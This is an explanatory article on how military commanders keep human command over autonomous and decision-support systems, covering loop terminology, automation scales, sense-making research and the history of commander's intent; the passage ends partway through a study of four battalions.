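# The human role in commanding autonomous military systems

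## What do command and control mean when part of the force is automated?

Command and control is how a military commander decides what a force will do and makes sure the force does it. For most of its history, people performed every role, but machines now perform some of them. Drones scout ahead of soldiers, some missile batteries fire unless an operator objects, and headquarters software merges sensor reports into one map or ranks possible plans. Armed forces therefore have to decide what people should still do and who is accountable when a machine makes a mistake.

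The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual of doctrine (official teaching on how a force operates), defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. That edition restored the phrase, which Army doctrine had dropped. Rich Creed, whose directorate writes the manuals, said in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that command and control was "still fundamental to the art and science of warfare". Mission command is one way of exercising command and control, in which superiors state the result they want and leave the method to subordinates.

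### What a commander can hand over

Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force will do, and the exercise of that authority. The Army manual also includes leadership and defines command as personal: "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Control is narrower. It means monitoring and adjusting how subordinates carry out their orders, and it relies on direction, feedback, information and communication. Australian doctrine makes a similar distinction. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises that doctrine as giving a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, along with the tasks of making decisions and leading, while control concerns how orders are implemented.

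The Army manual describes control as more a science than an art because it depends on things a staff can measure, such as how fast a column moves, how much it consumes and what its weapons do. Software handles such quantities well, which helps explain why control is easier to automate than command.

Commanders delegate because no single person knows enough, or works fast enough, to make every decision in a battle. The rule is that they can delegate authority but not responsibility. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use the authority they are given, and the commander still answers for the subordinates. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard extends this rule to machines, arguing that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while keeping command.

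Command and control can reasonably be extended to machines, but doing so changes who answers for the result. When a captain delegates to a lieutenant, both are responsible. A machine holds no rank and no court can try it, so the lieutenant's share of the responsibility falls to the people around the machine.

Gagnard's examples show where the line between command and control is hard to draw. One is an order to search a defined area and identify the enemy there. The other, meant for a war between major powers in a place without civilians, is an order to "identify and destroy targets" in a defined area. Searching fits easily under control. Choosing what to destroy is harder to classify because it looks like a decision, and Gagnard counts decision-making as part of command. One reply is that the commander has already made the decision by fixing the area and the kind of target, and the machine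 only applies it. The strength of that reply depends on how well the commander could foresee what the machine would encounter, and much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about this question of foresight.

Commanders are responsible for deciding how much control to delegate. The U.S. Army manual lists factors that should guide this decision, including the level of risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, training, trust and shared understanding. The list was written for human subordinates, and several of the factors, especially trust and shared understanding, have no obvious equivalent in a machine.

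### One cycle of an operation

The Army divides an operation into planning, preparing, executing and assessing. The manual recommends fairly centralised control for operations such as a brigade crossing a river under fire.

In planning, the commander assesses the situation, decides what the operation should achieve, and has the staff develop several candidate plans, called courses of action. Automation can help with the first and last of these tasks. Some programs combine radar, satellite and drone reports into a picture of the far bank. Others generate crossing plans or use quick simulations to look for flaws in a plan the staff has already drawn up.

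The commander picks a plan and turns it into orders that specify which battalion crosses where, with what support and for what purpose. While units prepare, human subordinates read the order, ask questions and fill in the gaps. An unmanned boat or aircraft needs the same order expressed as routes, coordinates and limits, so a person or program has to translate it.

Drones may go ahead of soldiers. Under a 2025 revision of the U.S. Army's main operations manual, units are to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army updates doctrine across force to integrate drone lessons*. Doctrine is following the equipment, since most of the past year's effort had gone into fielding the systems and learning to use them, Creed said in the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*. These machines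 vary a good deal in how much they do on their own. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), by the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, described a fleet of remotely piloted aircraft that pilots on the ground mostly steered by hand or from waypoint to waypoint. It forecast more autonomy where jamming cuts the radio link or where a person would be too slow.

Assessment continues throughout the crossing. The staff compares reports from the river with the plan, and the commander shifts guns or commits the reserve. Software can count the vehicles that have crossed and raise an alert when the crossing falls behind schedule. Because the four activities overlap, an automated assessment of the first hour feeds into the plan for the second. A commander could approve every order in this cycle and still see very little information that software had not already sorted.

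### Machines that act and software that advises

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to reach a set goal, within limits and without step-by-step human direction. The U.S. Air Force study contrasts this with traditional automation, which performs only the specific tasks its designers built it for. An autonomous system should also cope with circumstances it wasn't programmed for. Autonomy doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside the vehicle. A pilot on the ground can fly an empty aircraft by hand, and a crewed fighter can contain functions that act alone.

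There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Hepworth and colleagues report that the most cited definition comes from the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Most of the literature treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a weapon may steer itself and search for targets on its own but still wait for a person before firing.

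A decision-support system informs or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. Hepworth and colleagues describe perhaps the purest case, an AI system that turns streams of sensor data into a shared picture for commanders but makes no recommendations or decisions. They concede that it influences what commanders think, but add that all information does.

Comparing a machine's fused picture to a scout's report somewhat understates the machine's influence, because the scout's report is one of many that reach the commander, while the fused picture can determine which reports the commander sees at all. The line between advising and acting identifies who takes the formal step, but it is a poor guide to how much the machine contributed to the outcome.

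### In, on and out of the loop

Some of the vocabulary for sharing work between people and machines comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of these vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator might record a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with one button, and take back the controls if the arm slipped. This is an example of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and steps in when needed.

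In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan apply the idea of supervisory control to military work. They describe an operator who gives the computer commands and receives feedback only intermittently. They use the term for mission planning and intelligence work as well as unmanned vehicles, because in all three the person now relies less on manual skill and more on planning and judgement.

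The "loop" is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody has the opportunity to intervene. (Psychologists also say "out of the loop" of a supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing, which is a different problem.)

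The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can use either of the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, the operator can veto a launch, and Cummings and colleagues put the time available to do so at about 15 seconds. The same person can sit at the same console in either mode, but if they do nothing, a missile launches only in automatic mode.

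The Air Force study's example of full autonomy is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. The system monitors for an impending crash into the ground, computes possible escape paths, takes the controls at the last possible instant, levels the wings and returns control to the pilot. Few people would find this sinister. The function is narrow and the pilot would hardly want to crash, so little is lost by taking the person out of the loop. The loop terms always describe the human's role in a particular function, and they don't indicate how much harm that function can do.

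### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also set out a ten-level scale of automation, on which the machine takes over progressively more of a task. Later writers have simplified the wording to something like this:

| Level | The machine | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
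| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once approved | Must approve (in the loop) |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed delay | May veto during the delay (on the loop) |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | May never hear |
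| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part |

The scale ranks arrangements but does not measure how much they differ. The Patriot's two modes sit at levels 5 and 6, and moving from the first to the second means that an operator's silence permits firing instead of preventing it, whereas moving from level 2 to level 3 only shortens the list of options the computer offers.

A larger difficulty is that one number has to describe a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Cummings and colleagues apply these stages to military command. They place monitoring friendly forces and surveillance networks under acquisition, fusing data for display under analysis,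 and planning, replanning and the rapid allocation of resources under decision selection. They doubt that even four stages are fine enough, and suggest dividing each into sub-tasks with their own levels.

An artillery headquarters might use software that automatically collects drone video, identifies enemy vehicles and predicts where they will be in ten minutes. An officer studies the result, chooses a target and reads the coordinates over the radio to a crew who aim and load the gun by hand. One might score this system's automation as 8 for acquisition, 8 for analysis, 2 for decision and 1 for action. The average is just under 5, which would put it beside a Patriot waiting for approval to launch, although the two have almost nothing in common. A guided weapon that flies itself to a target chosen by a person has the opposite profile to the artillery system, with little automation in analysis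 and a high level in action.

Separate scores also help a designer see where a change in automation will affect operators. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. The level 2 display gave operators detailed tables and some simple filtering. The level 3 display presented the same information graphically and added a search algorithm that narrowed the possible solutions. In early trials, military users generally agreed that the first display overloaded them, but they felt that the second left out detail they needed to understand the problem fully. The results were preliminary, but a difference of one level changed what users complained about, even though humans made the decision with both displays.

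Neither scheme settles how a force should divide work between people and machines. There are three answers to what commanders should do when machines can sense, plan, move and sometimes fire faster than anyone can follow. The first is that they should supervise, watching what the machines do and keeping the power to approve or stop it. Hepworth and colleagues would have them command through intent, stating the purpose and the limits and leaving the machine to find the method. The third is that people should reason alongside the machine, using software to test their reading of the battle and questioning its output before a person decides.

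## How do commanders make sense of a battle?

Commanders need to understand a battle whether they supervise machines, direct them by stating their intent, or reason alongside them. Psychologists call the deliberate effort to understand events sense-making, and some people are much better at it than others. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* quotes an example from a 2007 chapter by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues.

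During a U.S. Marine Corps exercise, a young sergeant leading a reconnaissance team saw an enemy tank move along a desert trail and take cover, and reported it to headquarters. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank. He knew that tanks tend not to operate alone, so he checked the positions from which another tank could cover the first, and found a second tank. He used the pair's position to work out where the next section should be, and continued until he had found a whole tank company blocking a choke point. A force that size probably had a command or supply unit nearby, and he soon spotted a well-camouflaged logistics post.

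### Data and frames

The data/frame model, developed by Klein and colleagues, explains why the sergeant and the general understood the same desert differently. Attfield, Fields and Baber, in *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, describe it as the theory of sense-making with the most traction among researchers who study decisions in real working conditions. A frame is the explanation, story or mental model that a person uses to decide which data count and what they mean. The sergeant saw a tank taking cover, while the general saw one piece of a larger manoeuvre and so had reason to search places that the sergeant did not.

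*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the U.S. Army, describes how people make sense of a situation. One or two striking facts serve as anchors and suggest a first frame. The person uses that frame to look for more facts, separate relevant ones from noise and interpret them. The new facts then extend or change the frame. Commanders therefore start interpreting data as soon as they have it.

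Hardly anyone has a complete mental model of something as complicated as a battle. Sieck and colleagues think that even experts build their frames on the spot from fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect. The general's knowledge that tanks tend not to operate alone is one such fragment.

Deliberate sense-making usually starts with a surprise, and the model describes six ways a person may respond. They can elaborate the frame by adding facts and filling gaps, question it because something does not fit, or preserve it by dismissing or explaining away facts that do not fit. They can also compare it with a rival frame, seek a new one by looking for fresh anchors, or reframe, which means adopting a different explanation and using it to reinterpret the old facts. The order varies, and in many cases a person never gets beyond elaborating.

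### The governor who met the enemy

One case in the Army report involves all six activities. It comes from an interview with a major who served in Afghanistan in 2002 as an information operations officer, a specialist in influencing what people in an area believe and do. The American force was too small to deny its adversaries a safe haven on its own, so it relied on Afghan help. In late June, official reports established that a provincial governor had been associating with those adversaries.

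There were three possible explanations for the governor's meetings. He might be hostile to the United States, he might be an opportunist who did not realise how the meetings looked, or he might be trying to improve relations between rival groups. Most of the major's colleagues already believed that Afghan officials could not be trusted, and they chose the first explanation. The major sought his own frame, using the governor's background for anchors. The governor had never been a soldier, had no known ties to America's adversaries in the previous ten years and actively supported the new government. The major concluded that the governor was a naive opportunist. He then elaborated this frame by looking for a motive for disloyalty, but he found none, since the governor was secure, had enough to live on and kept out of militias and drug trafficking.

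In July a second report of a meeting arrived, and the major began to question his explanation. Then he heard that the governor had been out of town for two or three weeks, in a region where people did not disappear without a reason. By the end of the month he was comparing two frames, opportunism and hostility, and could not decide between them. Intelligence staff offered a range of reasons for the absence, but operations moved so fast that hardly anyone took them into account.

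In August the Americans learned that the governor had been away for good reasons and had often made long trips before. A junior officer from another unit also asked the governor about the meetings. He replied indirectly that he would keep seeing everyone with a stake in the region, which amounted to the bridge-building explanation. The major considered that explanation for the first time but kept his existing frame. He gave the conversation little weight because the officer was so junior, and he could not believe that the governor would continue the meetings if he knew how Americans saw them.

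The major reframed the governor's behavior at the end of August, when he and a senior leader met the governor. The governor listed everyone he had been meeting except the adversaries. The two Americans took the omission as a tactful way of saying that he understood their complaint and had his reasons. The senior leader accepted that the governor was trying to improve relations with the adversaries, and the major agreed because he trusted the leader's expertise. He had seen the meetings as treachery or foolishness, but now saw them as normal politics for a governor from a minority tribe.

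The report treats this last explanation as true but gives no independent proof. A colleague who still thought the governor was hostile could have taken the same omission as an attempt to hide something. Even the evidence that convinced the major depended on a frame for its meaning.

Explaining evidence away did little harm in this case, but it can be dangerous when the evidence is a warning. *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) describes a student pilot flying alone across Ohio. The first town below him looked larger than it did on his map, and he assumed that it had grown. A runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the direction on the map, and he ignored it. When another runway was more than 45 degrees off, he began to suspect that he was lost, but he checked his instruments and they showed him on course. He also noticed trees, which in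 that part of the country meant hilly land left uncleared for farming, and his route was supposed to be flat. He accepted that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east only when he reached the Ohio River, whose bends he could not explain away. His directional gyroscope was wrong by about 20 degrees, and he had been interpreting the landmarks to fit it.

### What experience changes

Sieck and colleagues developed the model over three years, partly from interviews and records of real incidents involving fire commanders, nurses and naval crews. In the first of their experiments, 12 information operations specialists, six experienced and six inexperienced, read a series of situation reports adapted from peacekeeping in Bosnia and said what they thought was happening. The reports mixed several story lines with irrelevant messages. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera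 outbreak, which spread when refugees moved to a second camp.

Phillips and Battaglia write that the results surprised the researchers, who had expected the experts to reason in more complex ways than the novices. Both groups drew the same kinds of inference about causes and effects. The experts knew more, so they found more connections, and they more often doubted the quality of a report. They also thought about what they could do to influence events. The novices more often dismissed important messages as noise.

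A later reanalysis covered 11 participants, five of them experts. The experts devoted 22% of their relevant remarks to decisions, compared with 11% for the novices, and they tended to work out what was happening before they proposed any action. Sieck and colleagues call this separation their most striking result, but the evidence is weak. With so few people, neither difference reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063 and 0.101). The novices also had an average of 18 years in the Army and were new only to information operations.

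The next, larger experiment had 60 participants: 20 civilians, 23 trainees who had nearly finished their information operations course, and 17 people with field experience, four of whom colleagues had named as experts. They all read the governor's story without its ending. About 77% of those with field experience questioned the evidence against the governor, compared with 45% of civilians. About 53% of the experienced group said Afghan culture mattered to the interpretation, compared with 22% of trainees and 5% of civilians.

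Only 17% of the trainees considered that the governor might be on America's side, compared with about half of both the civilians and the experienced group. Perhaps training had taught them to look for threats, and they had not yet met enough harmless officials to correct the habit, but one scenario is too little evidence to establish that.

The same people also read about a bus in Kosovo that took Serb students to college. American forces gradually withdrew its armoured escort, and the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. The numbers were the same for another useful question, whether someone other than the students was making the decision. Experience seems to have improved people's questions more than their answers. The students' mothers were keeping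 them at home, but only three of the 60 participants suggested anything of the kind, and those with field experience were no more likely to do so.

Skill at sense-making may also be hard to transfer from one situation to another. Phillips and Battaglia describe an experiment in which expert tacticians coached ten Marine lieutenants through simulated ambushes. Each ambush contained a different trap, such as an enemy who attacked from the flank or arrived in greater strength than expected. Learning to deal with one trap did not help the lieutenants anticipate the next, even though the terrain, units and mission were identical. They did improve on new terrain when the test contained a trap they had practised. If this holds more widely, armies cannot teach sense-making as a general skill, and an officer who is good at making sense of infantry battles may still be a novice with battles fought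 largely by drones.

### Awareness and recognition

Armed forces also use an older idea, situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A commander whose brigade is crossing a river might see six vehicles on the far bank, understand that they belong to the enemy's reserve, and expect them to reach the crossing in 20 minutes.

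Researchers can measure situation awareness because an instructor can pause an exercise and ask participants about each level. Phillips and Battaglia report that the team running the ambush experiment collected such data throughout. Endsley notes in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that designers have used the idea to develop displays, automated systems and training.

Phillips and Battaglia object that situation awareness is a state, whereas sense-making is the process of reaching it. They also reject the idea that the mind takes in data and then turns it into understanding, because people first have to select what to treat as data. Endsley reviewed the criticisms of the three-level model and the rival accounts, including sense-making, and concluded that the critics had misunderstood the model.

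The two ideas overlap. Klein and colleagues' 2007 chapter includes projecting future states among the functions of sense-making, according to Matuschak's notes on the chapter, *Klein et al*. But the ideas are useful for different things. Endsley's levels help identify where the student pilot went wrong, which was in understanding, since he perceived the towns and runways but didn't understand where he was. The data/frame model explains why he took so long to correct his mistake despite more evidence, since he interpreted each new landmark through the same mistaken frame.

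Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how a commander chooses what to do, which neither of these ideas covers in much detail. The model began with interviews of fire commanders. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief Klein interviewed said, "I don't make decisions", and claimed to just follow protocol. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, by Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, concluded that commanders recognised a fire as typical of a kind they knew, and that a typical course of action came to mind with it. They did not need to consider a second option. ShadowBox Training adds a step between recognising the situation and acting, in which experts imagine how the action would turn out.

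The recognition model explains how an experienced commander can act sensibly when there is no time for a staff to develop several courses of action. It works best when the situation is familiar. The data/frame model is more useful when a commander does not recognise what is happening or misreads it.

Commanders also act to find out what is going on. Phillips and Battaglia describe the commander of a warship with the AEGIS air-defence system who could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. He locked his weapon sights on it, and the pilot turned and flew away. The commander judged that the aircraft was hostile but no threat for the moment. Locking on was a deliberate way to get information that no sensor could have given him, though it risked provoking the pilot.

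### When to trust a commander's intuition

The recognition model depends on experience, and experience can mislead. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuitive judgement, examined this problem with Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They agree that professional intuition is sometimes marvellous and sometimes flawed. Its likely quality depends on whether the environment is predictable enough to learn and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn it. Larrick and Feiler likewise say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience produces expertise only if people receive immediate, accurate feedback.

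A fire commander can often see within minutes whether the water is working, but the major in Afghanistan needed two months of a deployment of about six to settle on an explanation for one governor's behaviour. Many officers never command in a major war. Several participants in the Army study, including some whom colleagues had nominated as experts, said their field was too new and complicated to have any experts. On the Kosovo bus problem, people with field experience tended to be slightly more confident than others but no more accurate.

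Kahneman and Klein reply that an environment can be highly uncertain and still reward skill. They give poker and warfare as examples, because in both, good moves reliably improve the odds even though they sometimes fail. Armies can also supply some of the missing feedback through exercises, as the lieutenants' mentors did.

This answers the objection for tactical problems that recur and can be rehearsed, such as where an enemy is likely to put a second tank. It is much less convincing for judgements about a foreign official's loyalty. It may also be less convincing for judgements about autonomous systems, because a software update can change how a machine behaves and make a commander's experience with it outdated. In such cases intuition can still suggest a first frame, but the commander has more reason to question it.

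### When software sorts the data first

Headquarters software now does some of the selecting that the general in the desert did himself. Sieck and colleagues warned in 2007 against expecting analysis tools to pass understanding directly to their users. The software changes the data people start from, but they still interpret a summary or a chart through their own frames, just as they would a raw report.

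That limits how much of a commander's thinking software can do, but sorting reports can still do harm. If a filter removes a report, the loss may not show until the commander needs to reframe, because reframing often means going back to facts that seemed irrelevant earlier. Suppose a program had been flagging contacts between Afghan officials and American adversaries. It would have passed on both reports about the governor's meetings, but it might well have left out the fact that he had often been away before.

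*Mixed-Initiative Sensemaking with Automation* (Alotaibi and Baber, 2022) is a very small study of how people respond when a machine organises information for them. Four women aged between 25 and 35 each received 22 cards with pieces of information about a fictional terrorist plot. They first sorted the cards into groups they chose themselves, and then under the labels who, what, where, when and how. In a second session, they sorted some of the cards again and used them to work out what attack was coming. This time each card was green, yellow or red to show how much confidence an imaginary computer had in it.

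Participants were much more consistent with their own groups than with the supplied labels, with average correlations between the two sessions of about 0.9 and 0.56 respectively. Alotaibi and Baber suggest that people should make their own frames and that the computer should adapt to them. However, familiarity may explain part of the gap, because participants had spent about 20 minutes on their own groups in the first session and only five on the supplied labels. The extra 15 minutes would also be hard to spare in a battle.

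The colours strongly affected participants, who ignored the red cards and avoided the yellow ones until they needed them. The researchers counted four green cards and one yellow card in use for the first problem, and three of each for the second. They conclude that people believe a computer's confidence ratings and will follow them even when that is not rational, which would be a form of automation bias. The experiment cannot support the claim about irrationality, because the researchers did not test what happens when the colours are wrong, and it is often sensible to set aside information that a source marks as doubtful. The study had only four participants and used no real software, so it is best read as a pilot for a larger one.

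*Evaluating the Benefits of Explicit and Semi-Automated Clusters for Immersive Sensemaking* (Tahmid, Lisle and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of grouping material in an immersive workspace: by hand, with partial automation, and with no explicit support. Partial automation was faster and users preferred it, but grouping by hand gave them more control. A commander with only minutes to decide would probably also choose partial automation, and would give up some control over the frame.

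Software has since taken on more of the work. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial agents that carry out analytical tasks people used to do. It treats humans and artificial agents as participants that perceive and act on shared data. Some recent tools use language models to propose themes and groupings for a collection of documents, and let the user rearrange the results or trace them to their sources. These tools select data and also suggest a possible frame for it.

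The timing of that offer could matter a great deal. According to Commoncog's summary of Klein's work, the earlier a flawed anchor enters a person's thinking, the harder it is to recover from. A commander who reads the machine's explanation before forming their own would therefore find any mistake in it especially hard to recover from. The problem may be greater in a headquarters, where many people would read the same explanation. *Collaborative sense making* (Baber et al., 2015) compared military intelligence personnel with conference participants on the same exercise and found that the work often involved parallel and overlapping explorations of the data. A single machine-made account could reduce that variety by giving everyone the same starting point.

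Software could instead wait to offer its explanation until the commander has settled on one. Phillips and Battaglia describe a training method called the crystal ball, in which an officer interprets a situation, hears that the interpretation is certainly wrong, and has to find another that fits the same facts. A program in a headquarters could similarly present the best rival explanation, along with the reports that the commander's explanation fits badly.

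## How does a commander's intent guide people when the plan fails?

Even a commander who understands a battle has to act through other people, and some of them will face events that nobody planned for. Armies prepare them with a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. This statement makes mission command possible because subordinates can work from it when the plan no longer fits.

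### From Prussia to the U.S. Army

After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers looked for a better way to command large armies spread over long distances. According to the U.S. Army's 2019 manual, they realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they had the authority to decide. Under the resulting approach, called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, a superior set a goal and a time limit, supplied the resources and left the planning to the subordinate. The subordinate had to adapt to what he saw, even if that meant departing from earlier instructions. The German army wrote mission tactics into its regulations in 1888.

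Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, favoured it for two reasons. He did not trust any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he expected detailed instructions to go out of date quickly. He also thought that commanders who kept intervening took on other people's work and ended up with more than they could do. He wrote that the advantage they hoped to gain was "largely illusory".

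American officers studied the German army closely after it defeated France in 1871. In *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 history of the idea, Patterson gives Eben Swift, an instructor at Fort Leavenworth, much of the credit for importing it. Swift illustrated German ideas about orders with examples from the American Civil War. The standard order in the Army's first formal doctrine, published in 1905, included a paragraph headed "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". But Swift wrote in 1906 that only the staff needed to know what the commander intended to do later. Staff officers would stand at key points on the battlefield and issue new orders in the commander's name.

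Many officers date commander's intent in American doctrine to 1982, when a new edition of *FM 100-5*, the U.S. Army's main operations manual, stressed mission orders and initiative among subordinates. Patterson found that intent appeared in that edition only in a section on mission orders. Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege had written a fuller definition for the final draft, using the German doctrine of the time, and the Army printed a nearly identical one in 1986. Wass de Czege did not consult earlier American doctrine, so Patterson concludes that the Army had rediscovered an idea it already had.

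Swift had expected commanders to update their intentions as a battle changed, in person or through their staff. The modern version was narrower in this respect. By 1993, Patterson complains, intent had become part of the written order, and the manuals made no provision for revising it face to face. Interest in the wider idea revived after 2012. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, attribute this to Iraq and Afghanistan, where centralised control had failed to keep up with events. The 2019 manual treats intent as one of seven principles of mission command, alongside competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

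### Purpose, method and end state

The purpose is the reason for the operation, the method is a broad outline of how the force will carry it out, and the end state is the situation the commander wants when the operation ends. Some people would leave out the method because it can obscure the goal and discourage subordinates from finding their own way to reach it, according to David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski in Stouffer and Farley's collection *Command Intent* (Canadian Defence Academy, 2008).

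Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, distinguish between a path and a state. A detailed method gives subordinates a path, which is a sequence of steps from start to end. If they meet an obstacle that the commander foresaw, they can switch to a contingency plan. If they meet one that nobody foresaw, they need to know which end states would be acceptable so that they can find another path themselves.

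Writing the statement is useful even before anyone reads it, because the commander and staff have to agree on what the problem is. Bryant and colleagues think this shared model of the operation is more valuable than a list of directives. Subordinate commanders then write their own intent to fit their superior's. The Army's manual encourages them to understand the intent of the commander two levels up, so a platoon leader should know what both the company and the battalion are trying to achieve.

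During an operation, subordinates need the commander's statement of intent mainly when events depart from the plan. It is also hardest to interpret then, because the commander wrote it with a different situation in mind.

### An order for guarding a river crossing

Suppose that a brigade is crossing a river by a single bridge, and a battalion commander sends a company to guard it. The company has three platoons and a captain in command. The order might read:

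> **Task:** From 0400, block the north road at Hill 210 until the brigade has crossed.
>
> **Purpose:** Prevent enemy tanks from firing on the bridge while the brigade is using it.
>
> **Method:** Stop the enemy as far from the river as you can. Keep one platoon near the bridge in reserve.
>
> **End state:** The brigade is across, the bridge can still carry supply trucks, and your company is ready to follow.

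At 0600 a scout reports that the enemy's tanks have left the north road and are coming down a forest track to the east, out of range of the two platoons on Hill 210. Jamming has cut the radio link to the battalion. If the captain stays on the hill, the company will carry out its task as written, but the tanks will reach the bridge.

The captain can tell from the purpose that the hill no longer matters much, since the battalion commander chose it only because the enemy was likely to come that way. The end state rules out blowing up the bridge. That would keep the tanks from crossing, but it would also divide the brigade and leave the supply trucks with no way over.

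The captain therefore sends the reserve platoon to where the track leaves the forest, and one platoon from the hill to join it. The third platoon stays to watch the north road, in case the tanks in the forest are a diversion. The captain also sends a runner to the neighbouring company, whose mortars might otherwise fire on the track, and reports the change to the battalion as soon as the radio works.

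The brigade might instead finish crossing two hours early. The company would then have completed its task and have no further instructions. The end state would give the captain a reason to gather the platoons near the bridge, ready to follow, while keeping enough soldiers on guard for the trucks to cross.

The captain has this freedom because guarding a bridge leaves more room for choice than the crossing does. But even in highly controlled operations, according to the Army's manual, the Army expects subordinates to use their initiative when their orders no longer make sense.

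Colonel Bernd Horn gives an example in Stouffer and Farley's collection. In August 1994, the Canadian commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda heard reports of mass killings in the southeast. He was short of troops, so he sent one platoon of fewer than 40 soldiers to confirm the reports and reassure the population by its presence. Nobody told the platoon how to do that. It patrolled so constantly, on foot and in vehicles, that local officials believed at least one company had arrived, and perhaps two. People began returning to their deserted villages. After about three weeks, an infantry battalion replaced the platoon.

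Horn credits the soldiers' clear understanding of what their commander wanted. In a less flattering story about his own unit, he describes giving his company commanders detailed orders after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to remove as much uncertainty as he could. Months later he saw that one platoon commander had passed on three lines, in effect: no idea what is happening, be ready to move, and may have to do security work anywhere.

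### Explicit and implicit intent

Even a complete order leaves a lot out. The order for the bridge does not cover civilians, but if refugees were on the forest track, the captain would probably know that the battalion commander did not want anyone to shell it. Commanders seldom write such things down. Gary Klein examined 35 U.S. Army intent statements and found that only five included outcomes the commander wanted to avoid.

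Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, Canadian defence scientists, developed a theory centred on what orders leave out. They spent a year talking to commanders from all three services and concluded that research on command and control had paid too much attention to communications equipment and too little to people. They define explicit intent as what a commander states openly, in orders or in answers to questions, and implicit intent as everything the commander leaves unsaid but assumes others will understand. Common intent is the explicit intent people share, plus whatever shared implicit intent is relevant to the operation.

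Pigeau and McCann draw intent as a pyramid. Explicit intent is the small tip, and below it are three layers of expectations, each larger than the one above. The first comes from personal experience, the second from military training and tradition, and the third from the wider culture, including its moral values. In the bridge example, the captain might know from experience that this battalion commander hates losing contact with neighbouring units, from training what "block" means, and from all three layers that refugees are not a target.

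Commanders can share explicit intent in a briefing, but implicit intent takes much longer because people acquire it through education, training together and watching how others behave. If the theory is right, a commander with a familiar team can give shorter orders, while a newly formed coalition will need longer ones and will still misunderstand some of them.

Bryant and colleagues find the theory useful but see no evidence that the layers influence people in the proportions the pyramid suggests. They add that it is often impossible to assign a belief to just one layer. They also warn that the theory risks becoming circular. Pigeau and McCann define command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action, so good command and control would require common intent by definition. To avoid this, researchers have to measure common intent separately and then see whether it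 improves performance.

In a multinational exercise with a headquarters spread across several countries, Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 participants whether various statements were true or false in light of the commander's intent. Philip Farrell analysed data from the same exercise and found that people were right about 70% of the time, which is better than guessing. The teams that worked most closely with the commander did best. Participants in countries where English was not the main language did worse but were just as confident, so confidence was a poor sign that people had understood the intent.

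### Shattuck's study of four battalions

Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer and psychologist, tested whether a commander's intent guides officers when something unexpected happens. Four active-duty battalions took part, each with its commander and four company commanders. Shattuck and Woods explain that each battalion commander received a brigade order and worked with his staff to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then wrote their own orders based on the battalion order and briefed him on them, so they had ample opportunity to learn what he wanted.

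An investigator read the orders and wrote two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, something prevented a company from completing its task, but the company could still help achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company completed its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response in both situations.

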